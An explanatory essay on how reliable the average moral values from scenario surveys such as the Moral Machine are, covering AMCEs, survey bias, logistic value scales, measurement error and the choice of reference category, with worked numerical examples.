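# How reliable are average moral values taken from scenario surveys?

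## What moral-machine surveys ask and what their numbers mean

Moral-machine surveys ask large numbers of people whom a machine should save in an imaginary accident, and researchers turn the answers into an average value for each kind of person, animal or outcome. The best known is the Moral Machine, a website that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. In one of its dilemmas, the brakes of a self-driving car fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside it. The visitor sees a picture of each outcome with the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one of the pictures. The site offers no third answer, so this is a forced choice.

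A single click is hard to interpret. A visitor who saves the passengers may be thinking of the boy, the pedestrians' age, or the signal they ignored, or may want the car to keep going straight. So the designers varied the features of the two groups at random across millions of questions. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature sways choices.

The supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) lists 20 characters: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, male and female athletes, executives and doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each side of a dilemma has one to five of them. A session has 13 scenarios. Twelve test six dimensions (species, age, gender, fitness, social status and number of characters), with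 two scenarios for each. The thirteenth is fully random and can set any mix of characters against any other.

Three further features vary across the twelve: whether the car must swerve or stay on course to spare a given group, whether each group is in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians cross legally, illegally or with no signal in sight. These features give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of each of about 1.42 million line-ups, or roughly 26 million possible scenarios.

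### The nine headline results

The published analysis used 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories, made by about 2.3 million people. For each feature, Awad and colleagues reported an average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that respondents spare a group when that feature of the group changes, averaged over all respondents and all other features. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine values. Because every forced choice spares exactly one side, the share of decisions that spare the preferred group is roughly one half plus half the AMCE.

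| Respondents tended to spare | AMCE | Approximate share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| The young over the elderly | 0.49 | 75% |
| Lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 | 68% |
| The fit over the large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
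| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

So 0.49 means that when respondents chose between a younger group and an older one, they saved the younger group about three times in four. It does not mean that they value a young life 49 percent more than an old one.

The labels also don't fully describe the scenarios behind them. "Young over elderly" covers children against the elderly, children against adults, and adults against the elderly, so an adult sometimes counts as the young side. For social status, the main analysis kept only the scenarios that set homeless people against executives, and left out those with doctors, criminals or pregnant women.

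The project's website reports country results on a different scale, where the country with the weakest preference on a dimension gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) bases its standard for robots on these scores, and it lists Japan's score for sparing the many as 0.00. That score means Japan's preference was the weakest among the 117 countries on the site, not that Japan had no preference.

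### Why researchers wanted the numbers

Awad and colleagues argued that car makers and legislators would have to settle such trade-offs before the cars reached the road, and that people might refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they found repugnant. As a test case, they compared the survey results with the rules for automated driving that an official German ethics commission published in 2017. The results agreed with the rule that puts human life above animal life. They also suggested strong public support for sacrificing the few to save the many, which the German rules neither required nor forbade. The results conflicted with the rules on age, because the commission wanted to prohibit any distinction based on personal features.

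The researchers thought officials need not follow public opinion, and they did not conclude that Germany should drop the prohibition. But they thought officials who refuse special protection to children should be ready to explain why, and to face public anger when a car kills a child to save someone older. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), they wrote more bluntly that policy experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs, though citizens' preferences might break a tie when the experts disagree. In a footnote that later users of the data have not always heeded, they added that they do not consider the responses sufficient on their own to inform the programming of cars. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article for the magazine *Behavioral Scientist*, members of the team called the proper role of crowdsourced ethics "modest yet valuable".

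The philosopher John Harris objected to the project, comparing it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. Paulo and colleagues, who examine his objections at length, reply that democratic lawmaking may properly draw on public preferences, within constitutional limits, and that research has not shown philosophers' moral intuitions to be more dependable than anyone else's. Harris's comparison also applies to a use of the survey that the researchers who ran it disclaimed. Still, accurate averages matter for both uses, because a wrong average misleads an official who only wants to anticipate public anger as much as one who intends to obey the public.

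Some later studies rely more heavily on the averages, so any error in the averages carries over into their results. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts 10,000 such scenarios to language models, computes nine AMCEs for each model, and measures alignment with human preferences as the distance between those nine numbers and the human ones. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the data to test methods of collective choice, treating 137 countries as voters, each with a set of weights fitted to the Moral Machine answers of people there.

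### Random and systematic error

The AMCE for age has a standard error of 0.0008. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researchers drew new samples in the same way. This one implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.488 to 0.492. Awad and colleagues left such intervals off their main chart because they were too narrow to matter.

That precision concerns only one kind of error. In *The total survey error framework*, part of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik asks readers to imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. The 1,000 estimates will scatter around their own mean, and this scatter is random error, which statisticians measure as variance. The mean itself may also sit some distance from the true value. That distance is systematic error, or bias. The two combine in a simple way:

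average squared error = bias² + variance

In a simple random sample, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of respondents, so surveying a hundred times as many people cuts the typical random error to a tenth. The bias term does not depend on the number of respondents. Suppose the true share of people who hold some view is about 50 percent, and a leading question pushes the estimate up by five points. With 100 respondents, the typical random error is also five points, and the total error is about seven. With 10,000 respondents, the random error falls to half a point and the total to just over five, and with a million the total is still about five.

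Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination showed the same thing with real data. In spring 2021, an American survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May, it estimated that 70 percent of adults had received at least one dose, while official records showed 53 percent, according to a news report from Harvard (2021). *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents missed the official figure by an average of 37 percentage points, while a designed survey about a tenth of that size missed by 14.

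The statistician Xiao-Li Meng named this pattern the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, showed how severe it can be with data from the 2016 US presidential election. He calculated that answers from about two million voters who were not a random sample would estimate Donald Trump's vote share no better than a simple random sample of about 400. Roughly two million people answered the Moral Machine.

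Researchers can check vaccination surveys against an official count, but no such count exists for moral preferences, so they can't calculate how far 0.49 is from the true preference for sparing the young. They can only change something about the survey that might cause bias and see whether the number changes.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

What people should change depends on what they mean by "reliable." Psychologists who design tests call a test reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated, and valid if it measures the right thing. In arguments about moral surveys, "reliable" tends to cover both, and people use it to ask at least four questions.

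The tiny standard error indicates that another few million visitors of the same kind would give nearly the same number. It doesn't show what the general public would say, because the visitors selected themselves. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers against treating the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

A different survey design might also give a different number. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the format of the Moral Machine, which had no option for treating them equally. The Moral Machine team responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They allowed that formats with and without that option might reflect one stable set of preferences, or might draw out "different facets of fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have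 yet to be solidified". The second possibility is more troubling for anyone who wants an average, because a better survey cannot measure a settled value that people do not yet have.

Even within the Moral Machine, the measured preference for people over pets depends on the design of the scenarios. In the scenarios that test species, equal numbers of humans and pets face each other, and the chance of being spared is 0.58 higher for humans. The researchers also estimated a value for each character separately, using fully random scenarios in which that character alone faces a randomly generated group. In these scenarios, replacing an adult with a cat lowers the chance of being spared by only 0.16, probably because a lone character often faces a larger group and tends not to be spared, whoever it is. Neither figure is a mistake, so someone who wants to know how much less respondents care about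 a cat than about a person could quote either.

A third question is whether the same people would answer the same way on another day. The Moral Machine cannot answer this, because its pool has 26 million scenarios and a visitor will almost never see the same one twice. The researchers did compare answers given at each position in a session, from first to thirteenth, and found similar AMCEs throughout. But that check covers only averages over many people within a single session. If as many respondents switch from saving the old to saving the young as switch the other way, the average stays the same even though many individual answers change. A switch is also not always an error, since people sometimes reconsider. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on aligning AI with human feedback that shifts over time, takes its title from that ambiguity.

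Finally, Awad and colleagues wanted to capture what people sitting in an armchair believe a machine should do, not to predict what the same people would do at the wheel. The scenarios simplify even that judgment, because respondents know for certain who each character is and who will die, whereas a real car would have to work with probabilities.

There is also direct evidence of a gap between people's choices and what they say ought to matter. After a session, visitors could move nine sliders to state how much each feature ought to matter, and the team analysed the settings of 585,531 people. The settings broadly matched the choices for every feature except social status. Respondents' choices favoured executives over homeless people, with an AMCE of 0.35, but the most common slider setting was equal treatment, even though the site had preset each slider to reflect the visitor's own choices.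 The team thought the choices may reveal a bias against low-status victims, and that respondents would probably be unhappy to see a car act on it. Collecting another 40 million decisions with the same survey design could reproduce the 0.35 exactly, but would not remove this gap.

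## How many choices become one average value

Researchers turn respondents' choices into averages in two main ways. They can compare how often respondents spare groups with and without a feature, which gives the AMCE. Or they can give each character a number, called its value-of-life coefficient, and use the difference between two characters' numbers to predict which one respondents will spare. Both methods are simple enough to check by hand on small examples.

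### From clicks to an AMCE

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) introduced the AMCE in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, a paper whose examples concern voters' decisions and attitudes toward immigrants. Awad and colleagues took the method over for the Moral Machine. They turned every answered question into two rows of data, one for each group on the screen. The group that the respondent spared gets a 1, and the group that the respondent sacrificed gets a 0. For age, the calculation is then:

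AMCE = (young groups spared ÷ all young groups) − (older groups spared ÷ all older groups)

Each of the two fractions is a marginal mean, and statisticians call the whole expression a difference in means. Suppose that 1,000 questions set a young group against an older one, and that respondents spare the young group in 745 of them. The marginal mean is 0.745 for the young and 0.255 for the older groups, and the difference is 0.49, the published figure. In general, if respondents spare the young group in a share p of the questions, they spare the older group in the remaining 1 − p, so

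AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Solving for p gives (1 + 0.49) ÷ 2 = 0.745, or about 74.5 percent of choices.

This shortcut works only because every age question on the Moral Machine sets a younger group against an older one. Most conjoint experiments draw the two sides independently, so the two candidates are often both young or both old. One must then win and the other lose, whatever the respondent thinks about age, which pulls both marginal means toward one half. Ganter (2021) proves in a supplement to *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* that if a feature has k equally likely levels, its AMCE cannot exceed 1 − 1/k. With two levels, the ceiling is 0.5, so an AMCE of 0.49 would mean that respondents chose the young candidate in 99 percent of contests between young and old. On the Moral Machine, where the ceiling is 1, an AMCE of 0.49 would mean that they chose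 the younger group 74.5 percent of the time.

Late in the project, Awad and colleagues added a few questions with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They noted that including these questions with equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, fitness, gender and social status, raise the effects of law, of staying on course and of being a pedestrian, and leave the effect of numbers unchanged. The effect for sparing humans over pets would then fall from 0.58 to about 0.29, below the 0.51 for sparing the larger group. So the familiar ranking, with species at the top, depends partly on which pairs the designers allowed.

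The difference in means estimates the effect of a feature only if three assumptions hold. First, nothing can carry over from one question to the next. A respondent who has just sacrificed three elderly people, and spares the next elderly group to even things out, breaks this assumption. Second, respondents' choices must not depend on which outcome appears on the left. Third, the features of each group must be assigned at random, and every combination that enters the average must have some probability of appearing.

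Awad and colleagues could test all three to some extent. Besides comparing the 13 positions in a session, they estimated every AMCE separately for groups on the left and on the right of the screen. Where the two estimates differed, the difference was small and the effect had the same direction. They also confirmed that the mix of scenarios visitors saw almost matched the intended mix.

The scenarios could not be fully random, though, because some combinations make no sense, such as a passenger crossing on a red light. If the team had compared all pedestrians with all passengers, only the pedestrians' average would have included people who were breaking the law. So they estimated the passenger effect using only scenarios without a crossing signal, and the law effect using only scenarios with pedestrians on both sides.

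The site also showed scenarios without a signal more often than scenarios with one. The team reweighted the answers so that each signal condition counted equally, because they thought the original proportions "do not reflect distributions in reality, and thus are not defensible". Equal proportions don't reflect real crossings either. An AMCE always averages over some mix of situations. If respondents care less about a victim's youth when the young group is jaywalking, a survey with more jaywalkers will produce a smaller AMCE for age.

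The average visitor made about 17 decisions, but someone who played ten sessions supplied ten times as many as someone who played one, and so had more weight in the averages. Frequent players also saw a summary of their choices after each session, and some may have adjusted their later answers in response. When the team recalculated the AMCEs using only each visitor's first complete session, their directions and sizes changed little.

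### How many people, and how strongly

The 74.5 percent figure is the share of choices that spared the young, not the share of people who would spare them. Three quarters of visitors might spare the young every time, or every visitor might do so three times in four, depending on who else is in the scenario. The average over choices would be the same in both cases. It can even be above 50 percent when most people prefer to spare the old.

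A survey of five imaginary people shows how individual choices are combined into one average value. Each question shows one pedestrian on each side and describes them by two features. X is sex, with x1 for a woman and x0 for a man. Z is the crossing signal, with z1 for a pedestrian who obeys it and z0 for one who doesn't. The survey draws every value with a probability of one half, independently on each side. Two people decide by sex first and spare the woman, and they look at the signal only if the sexes match. The other three decide by the signal first and spare the pedestrian who obeys it. If both pedestrians obey the signal or neither does, these three decide by sex and spare the man.

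One respondent might decide by sex, always sparing a woman over a man. A woman in the survey faces a man half the time and survives. The other half, she faces another woman and has an even chance. Her overall chance of survival is 0.75 and a man's is 0.25, so this respondent's AMCE for x1 is +0.50.

Suppose a respondent decides by the signal, Z, and considers sex only when the signals match. Half of a woman's opponents differ from her on Z, and she has an even chance against them. A quarter are men with the same signal, and she always loses to them. The remaining quarter are identical to her, so the respondent has to guess. Her overall chance of winning is 0.25 + 0 + 0.125 = 0.375, a man's is 0.625, and the AMCE for x1 is −0.25.

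The average over the five people is (2 × 0.50 − 3 × 0.25) ÷ 5 = +0.05. The survey would show a slight preference for sparing women, although three of the five people prefer to spare men.

The same five people produce other averages if the survey pairs the pedestrians differently:

| Pairs in the survey | AMCE for women, each of the two who decide by sex | AMCE for women, each of the three who decide by signal | Average of all five |
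|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and signal random on both sides | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Always a woman against a man, signal random | +1.00 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Always a woman against a man, same signal for both | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 |

The Moral Machine resembles the design in the middle row. It contrasts opposites on the feature under test and randomly varies the signal and the car's course. Only the last design, which removes every other difference, gives an average with the same sign as the majority's preference.

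The political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik centred their critique of conjoint experiments on a proof that a positive AMCE does not imply that most voters prefer the feature (recounted in Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*). They concluded that the AMCE is largely uninformative about the questions political scientists care about.

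Their proof also shows that the AMCE is a rescaled difference in average Borda scores. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. The imaginary survey has four possible pedestrians. A respondent who decides by sex gives the two women 3 and 2 points and the two men 1 and 0, so women lead by 2 points on average. A respondent who decides by the signal gives the men 3 points and 1 point and the women 2 and 0, so women trail by 1 point on average. Dividing these differences by four, the number of possible pedestrians, gives the AMCEs of +0.50 and −0.25. A feature that someone uses only to break ties moves a profile one place in the ranking, while the feature that person looks at first moves it further.

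Bansak and colleagues accept this arithmetic and extend it to surveys in which some profiles are more common than others. Their extension requires the two sides of each question to be independent, which the Moral Machine's opposed groups are not. They dispute the conclusion, however. Three of the four introduced the AMCE, so they are defending their own tool, but they have a good example. Suppose that most voters, being right-handed, would prefer a right-handed candidate, all else equal. Counting the voters with that preference would show an enormous majority for right-handedness, perhaps larger than for any policy. The count would be useless for understanding elections, because real candidates differ in many ways that matter more. The AMCE for handedness would be close to zero, which they consider the right result.

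Bansak and colleagues also show that, in an election that resembles the survey, the AMCE equals the average change in a candidate's share of the vote when the feature changes. If the AMCE for women were +0.05, a woman would get an average of five percentage points more of the vote than a comparable man, with each facing a randomly drawn opponent. Bansak and colleagues have found published work that misreads such a result as women beating men by five points. The AMCE also doesn't give the change in a candidate's probability of winning, because the effect of a few extra points on who wins depends on how close the races are.

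How far this defence applies to accidents depends on what officials want to know. Victims, like candidates, differ in several ways at once. If officials want to predict how much public support a car's choice would gain because the survivor was young, an average that accounts for competing features is the right kind of number. But the vote-share result requires a random sample of the public and a realistic mix of cases, and the Moral Machine has neither.

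An official deciding whether to forbid all distinctions by age would instead ask how many people want such distinctions at all, which the AMCE does not measure. "Strength" here also means only the priority a person gives to one feature over the others in the survey. Someone may care deeply about sparing children and still put a larger number of lives first. The Moral Machine's age questions have equal numbers on both sides, so that person's concern for children shows up in full. In a survey that varied age and numbers together, much of that concern would not show in the results.

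Researchers also can't easily use the same data to count how many people prefer the young. They would need to ask each person many questions about age, and a Moral Machine session has two. Bansak and colleagues consider this essentially infeasible with conjoint data of the usual size, and suggest asking people directly. The sliders that visitors could set after a session come closer to a direct question.

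Ganter distinguishes between using a conjoint experiment to learn what people prefer and using it to learn how a feature affects a profile's chance of being selected from a varied field. The AMCE suits the second purpose. As a measure of preference, Ganter argues, it also reflects the makeup of the field, such as how often a young candidate is paired with another young one. Among 61 forced-choice studies in six political science journals, Ganter found none that asked purely about selection, yet nearly all used the AMCE or something derived from it. Bansak and colleagues reviewed 82 articles on voting and found that 87 percent studied vote shares or individual votes. The two counts are compatible because many of the 82 articles are not conjoint experiments, so Ganter's count is the one that bears on how researchers use the AMCE in practice.

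Ganter's replacement, the average component preference, uses only questions in which the two sides differ on the feature of interest. For a feature with two levels, it is the share of those questions in which respondents choose the side with a given level, minus one half. For age on the Moral Machine, this is 0.745 − 0.5 = 0.245, exactly half the AMCE, because there are no comparisons between groups of the same age to exclude. Ganter's objection about comparisons between two young candidates therefore doesn't apply to the headline results, although the new measure puts them on a different scale.

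Average component preferences can also point the opposite way from the majority. In the imaginary survey, when the choice is directly between women and men, two respondents always spare the women and the other three do so a quarter of the time, which averages to 55 percent. The average component preference is therefore +0.05 in favour of women, even though three of the five respondents prefer to spare men. As Bansak and colleagues point out, Ganter's measure is also an average over people and situations, so it combines the direction and strength of preferences just as the AMCE does.

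### One number for each character

An AMCE describes a feature, and it does not predict what people would choose between a particular boy and a particular dog. One could ask about every possible pair, but the number of pairs grows quickly: 18 options already make 153. A value scale avoids this by giving each option a single number. If the boy has value a and the dog has value b, then

chance of sparing the boy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

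where e is about 2.718. Equal values give a chance of 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. This is the form of the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Logistic regression finds the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the gaps count, since adding ten to every value would change no prediction, and so it makes no sense to divide the boy's value by the dog's.

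Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) tested such a scale in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. Participants wore a headset and sat at the wheel of a virtual car on a suburban road. Fog hid the road ahead until two obstacles appeared, one in each lane. Drivers could use the arrow keys to change lanes until about 15 metres before impact, but could not brake. They had four seconds to decide in slow trials and one second in fast trials, and a rising tone marked the time left. The picture froze and faded to black just before the collision.

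The 17 obstacles included inanimate objects, animals, people and groups, and an empty lane served as an eighteenth option. The 105 participants were mostly university students or visitors to a philosophy conference. Sütfeld and colleagues excluded one person who had partly misunderstood the task and three whose decisions ran opposite to the model's predictions more than half the time. The remaining 101 each made nine decisions under each time limit, which gives 909 slow and 909 fast trials, or about six for each pair of options at each speed.

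The researchers fitted three models to the pooled trials. The pairing model has a separate number for every pair. The obstacle model has one value for each obstacle and one for the empty lane. The cluster model has one value for each of five categories: empty lane, objects, animals, humans, and groups. All three models include a term for the car's starting lane and another for a general preference for the left or right lane. To measure accuracy, the researchers repeatedly fitted each model to nine tenths of the trials and used it to predict the remaining tenth. They also computed the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises a model for every extra number and is better when lower.

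| Model | Fitted numbers | Accuracy, four seconds | BIC, four seconds | Accuracy, one second | BIC, one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 1,349 | 78.8% | 1,564 |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 557 | 80.8% | 771 |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 497 | 80.5% | 691 |

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Sütfeld and colleagues' conclusion that a single scale can adequately describe people's decisions in these situations. In the slow trials, the obstacle model's lead over the pairing model was about 21 trials out of 909. The researchers attribute this lead to overfitting, because with six trials per pair the pairing model fits chance patterns that don't recur. With a larger survey, the pairing model might catch up. The pair-by-pair estimates from the slow trials also put the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. No single scale can reproduce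 this circular ranking, but six trials per pair are too few to show whether it was real. Excluding three people because they disagreed with the predictions would also have helped a model's accuracy, but by no more than a few points.

The cluster model's result is a bigger problem for assigning a value to each kind of person. On the obstacle model's scale for slow trials, the boy has a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12. The gap is 0.64, and 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.64) = 0.655, so the model predicts that drivers will spare the boy 65.5 percent of the time. Yet the cluster model, which gives the boy and the man the same value, predicts almost as well and has a better BIC. Sütfeld and colleagues had hypothesized that differences within categories would matter. They rejected that hypothesis for their data but still expected such differences to emerge from a larger sample.

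When two obstacles belong to the same category, the cluster model predicts the driver's choice from the car's starting lane. In the slow trials, the starting-lane coefficient has a size of 0.47, which means drivers facing two equally valued obstacles stayed in their lane about 62 percent of the time. The starting lane influenced choices nearly as much as a boy's estimated advantage over a man.

Most of the accuracy must therefore come from easy cases, such as a person against an object. The scale's predictions can be wrong for harder pairs. It gives the man a value of 2.12 and the woman 1.79, which predicts that drivers will sacrifice the man in 41.8 percent of their direct contests. In the slow trials, drivers sacrificed him in four out of five. The two results can differ because the man's value is based on all his contests, including those with animals and objects, and only a few of these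 are with the woman. If people follow a special rule for choices between a man and a woman, a single scale cannot represent it.

Sütfeld and colleagues speculate that there is such a rule, and that it comes from a wish to give the socially acceptable answer. They cite an earlier virtual-reality study by Skulmowski and colleagues, in which participants sacrificed the man in around 58 percent of such cases. In their own fast trials, where drivers had less time to think about appearances, drivers saved the man in four cases out of seven. But they warn against making much of so few cases, and a quick calculation supports them. Even if the model's 41.8 percent were exactly right, in about one in ten sets of five trials drivers would sacrifice the man at least four times.

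### What the scale uses as its unit

Values on a logistic scale have no natural unit such as lives or years. The model works as if, in every trial, a driver added a random disturbance to each obstacle's value and spared the one with the higher total. The disturbance stands for wandering attention, slips of the finger and passing moods. Logistic regression fixes the typical size of this disturbance in advance and expresses all the values relative to it. If the disturbances doubled in size while drivers valued everyone as before, every fitted value would halve. The gap between the boy and the man would drop from 0.64 to 0.32, and the predicted chance of sparing the boy would drop from 65.5 to about 58 percent.

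Something like this happened under time pressure. With one second to decide, the range from the lowest to the highest coefficient was half as wide as with four seconds, and the difference between the two sets of values was statistically significant (p = 0.037). The share of trials in which drivers hit the only obstacle even though the other lane was empty rose from 2.8 to 12.0 percent. Hardly anyone does this on purpose, so the researchers treated this share as an error rate.

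The researchers could not tell whether people's judgments had become less clear-cut or whether the extra errors explained the whole change. A rough conversion suggests that errors could explain most of it. On the logistic scale, a mistake rate of 2.8 percent corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 between the obstacle and the empty lane, and a rate of 12 percent to a gap of about 2.0. Errors alone would therefore shrink the largest gaps by more than 40 percent, so the smaller gaps do not show that drivers in a hurry care less about the difference between a person and an object.

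Disagreement between people affects the scale in the same way as indecision within each person, because Sütfeld and colleagues pooled everyone's trials. Suppose two thirds of drivers always saved the boy and one third always saved the man. The fitted gap between the boy's value and the man's would be about 0.69. It would be the same if every driver saved the boy two times out of three. To separate firm disagreement from shared uncertainty, researchers need enough answers from each person to fit a preference vector for that person. Some designers fit such vectors and then average them to steer a machine.

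For the same reason, values from different surveys are hard to compare. The Moral Machine's 74.5 percent for the young corresponds to a gap of about 1.07 on a logistic scale, much larger than the 0.64 between boy and man in the virtual car. But the website's visitors had no time limit and no lanes to manage, and adults counted as "young" when compared with the elderly. The difference could just as easily come from more consistent choices or different characters as from greater concern for youth.

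Noise also affects AMCEs. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight well-known political science studies with 9,472 respondents. When asked the same question twice within moments, people picked the same profile only about 75 percent of the time, halfway between chance and perfect consistency.

In the simplest case, every answer has the same chance t of being reversed by error, independently of the others. Two answers to the same question then match if both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − t)² + t² = 0.75, and t is about 0.15. Such errors multiply every AMCE by 1 − 2t, or about 0.71. If visitors to the Moral Machine were equally inconsistent, a measured 0.49 for age would correspond to an error-free value of about 0.69. Real errors may be more frequent on some questions than on others, and Clayton and colleagues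 find that correcting for errors usually strengthens a result but sometimes weakens it or reverses its sign.

The Moral Machine's data may show the same shrinkage. The site showed its characters as small icons, and visitors could press a button to read a description of them. The characters' features had larger effects on the choices of visitors who read the descriptions. Awad and colleagues took this as a sign that their published figures may be too low, although visitors who read descriptions may also be more careful to begin with.

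## How the choice of reference changes the estimate

In the Moral Machine's list of characters, a girl has a value of +0.15 and a cat has a value of −0.16, relative to an adult man or woman, whose value Awad and colleagues set to zero. A different reference level would change every character's number but not the gaps between characters, so the choice hardly matters in a plain list of differences. It matters more when researchers compare two groups of respondents. The estimate can also change with the characters it is compared with in the survey, or with the unit researchers use to state a ratio.

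### Moving the zero point

If the cat were the reference, every value would rise by 0.16. The cat would be at 0, the adult at 0.16 and the girl at 0.31, and the gap between girl and cat would still be 0.31. Johfre and Freese (2021) explain algebraically in *Reconsidering the Reference Category* why researchers have to choose some zero point. A model with a constant and a separate number for each of k categories has k + 1 unknowns, but the data supply only k averages. Fixing one category at zero leaves k unknowns, and subtraction then gives the gap between any two of the others.

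Readers may still take the zero for the normal case. Johfre and Freese examined recent tables in two leading social science journals and found that 82 percent of those with race or gender variables used white people or men as the reference. Only about half of the tables with race variables, and a fifth of those with gender variables, named the reference. The Moral Machine team named theirs, but their list has a similar slant because it starts from "man or woman" and presents elderly, large and homeless people as departures from an ordinary adult.

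The zero point also affects how precise the list appears. A survey might show most characters 10,000 times each but a firefighter only 100 times. If respondents spare each character about half the time, the standard error of a marginal mean is roughly 0.5 ÷ √n, which is 0.005 for a common character and 0.05 for the firefighter. With a common character as the zero point, the values of the other common characters have a standard error of √(0.005² + 0.005²), or about 0.007. With the firefighter as the zero point, the same data give those values a standard error of about 0.05, seven times as large.

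A reader of such a list can easily miss real differences. Gayle and Lambert (2007), in *Using Quasi-variance to Communicate Sociological Results from Statistical Models*, give an example from about 1.1 million English census records. Their model predicts whether people report good health, with the North East of England as the zero point. The North West has a value of 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.11. Yorkshire and the Humber has a value of 0.12, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.14. The intervals overlap, so a reader might conclude that the two regions could be equally healthy. But both intervals include the uncertainty about the North East, and that shared part cancels when one value is subtracted from the other:

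variance of the gap = variance of first value + variance of second value − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two estimates vary together, which they do here because both are measured relative to the North East. Leaving it out would give a standard error of 0.015 for the gap between the regions. The correct standard error is 0.008, and the gap is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

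Published tables rarely include covariances because there are so many. The Moral Machine's list has 18 characters besides the adult man and woman, which makes 153 pairs. Firth (1998), in *QV Calculator*, offers a shorter alternative called quasi-variances. Each category, including the reference, gets one number, and the variance of the gap between any two categories is approximately the sum of their numbers. A program chooses the numbers so that these sums are as close as possible, in relative terms, to the exact variances of all the gaps.

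Firth's example is a model of damage to five types of ship. The last column below gives the standard errors with type 3 as the reference, calculated from the quasi-variances.

| Ship type | Value with type 1 as zero | Standard error | Quasi-variance | Standard error with type 3 as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0.0404 | 0.425 |
| 2 | −0.543 | 0.231 | 0.0127 | 0.391 |
| 3 | −0.687 | 0.427 | 0.1400 | none |
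| 4 | −0.076 | 0.378 | 0.1050 | 0.495 |
| 5 | 0.326 | 0.307 | 0.0539 | 0.440 |

Type 3 has the least precise estimate, so using it as the zero point would make every other value look uncertain. To compare types 2 and 5, a reader needs only their quasi-variances. The difference is 0.869, with a standard error of √(0.0127 + 0.0539) = 0.258, which matches the exact calculation. A reader who had only the usual standard errors and ignored the covariance would get 0.384, about 50% larger.

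The Moral Machine has so much data that none of this affects its list. The values for the girl and the cat each have a standard error of 0.003, about 1% of the 0.31 gap between them. Quasi-variances would help more in a small study, such as the virtual-driving experiment, where each option appeared in only about 100 slow trials.

Another way to avoid singling out one category is to compare each with the average of all categories, or with all the others together. Freese and Johfre (2022), in *Binary contrasts for unordered polytomous regressors*, discuss both. The gaps again stay the same. But the average depends on which categories are included, so adding a rabbit and a hamster to the Moral Machine would probably raise the reported value of every human.

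### Comparing two groups of respondents

Suppose researchers want to know which of two groups cares more about sparing children. Their survey has three ages and produces these marginal means:

| | Adult | Child | Elder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Group 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Both groups spare children equally often (0.70). If the adult is the reference level, the child's value is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 in group 1 and 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 in group 2, so group 1 seems to favour children more. If the elder is the reference level, the child's value is 0.40 in group 1 and 0.50 in group 2, so group 2 seems to favour children more.

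The reversal comes from the groups' disagreement about the reference level. Each group's value for the child is its marginal mean for the child minus its marginal mean for the reference level. Here the groups have the same marginal mean for the child, so the difference between their values is just their difference on adults, or on elders, with its sign changed. If the groups differed on the child and on the reference by the same amount and in the same direction, the comparison would show no disagreement.

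Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found this problem in published political science. Researchers often estimate AMCEs separately for groups such as men and women, and read a larger effect as stronger support. The paper shows that such comparisons can have "arbitrary sign, size, and significance", because all three depend on which level the researchers chose as the reference.

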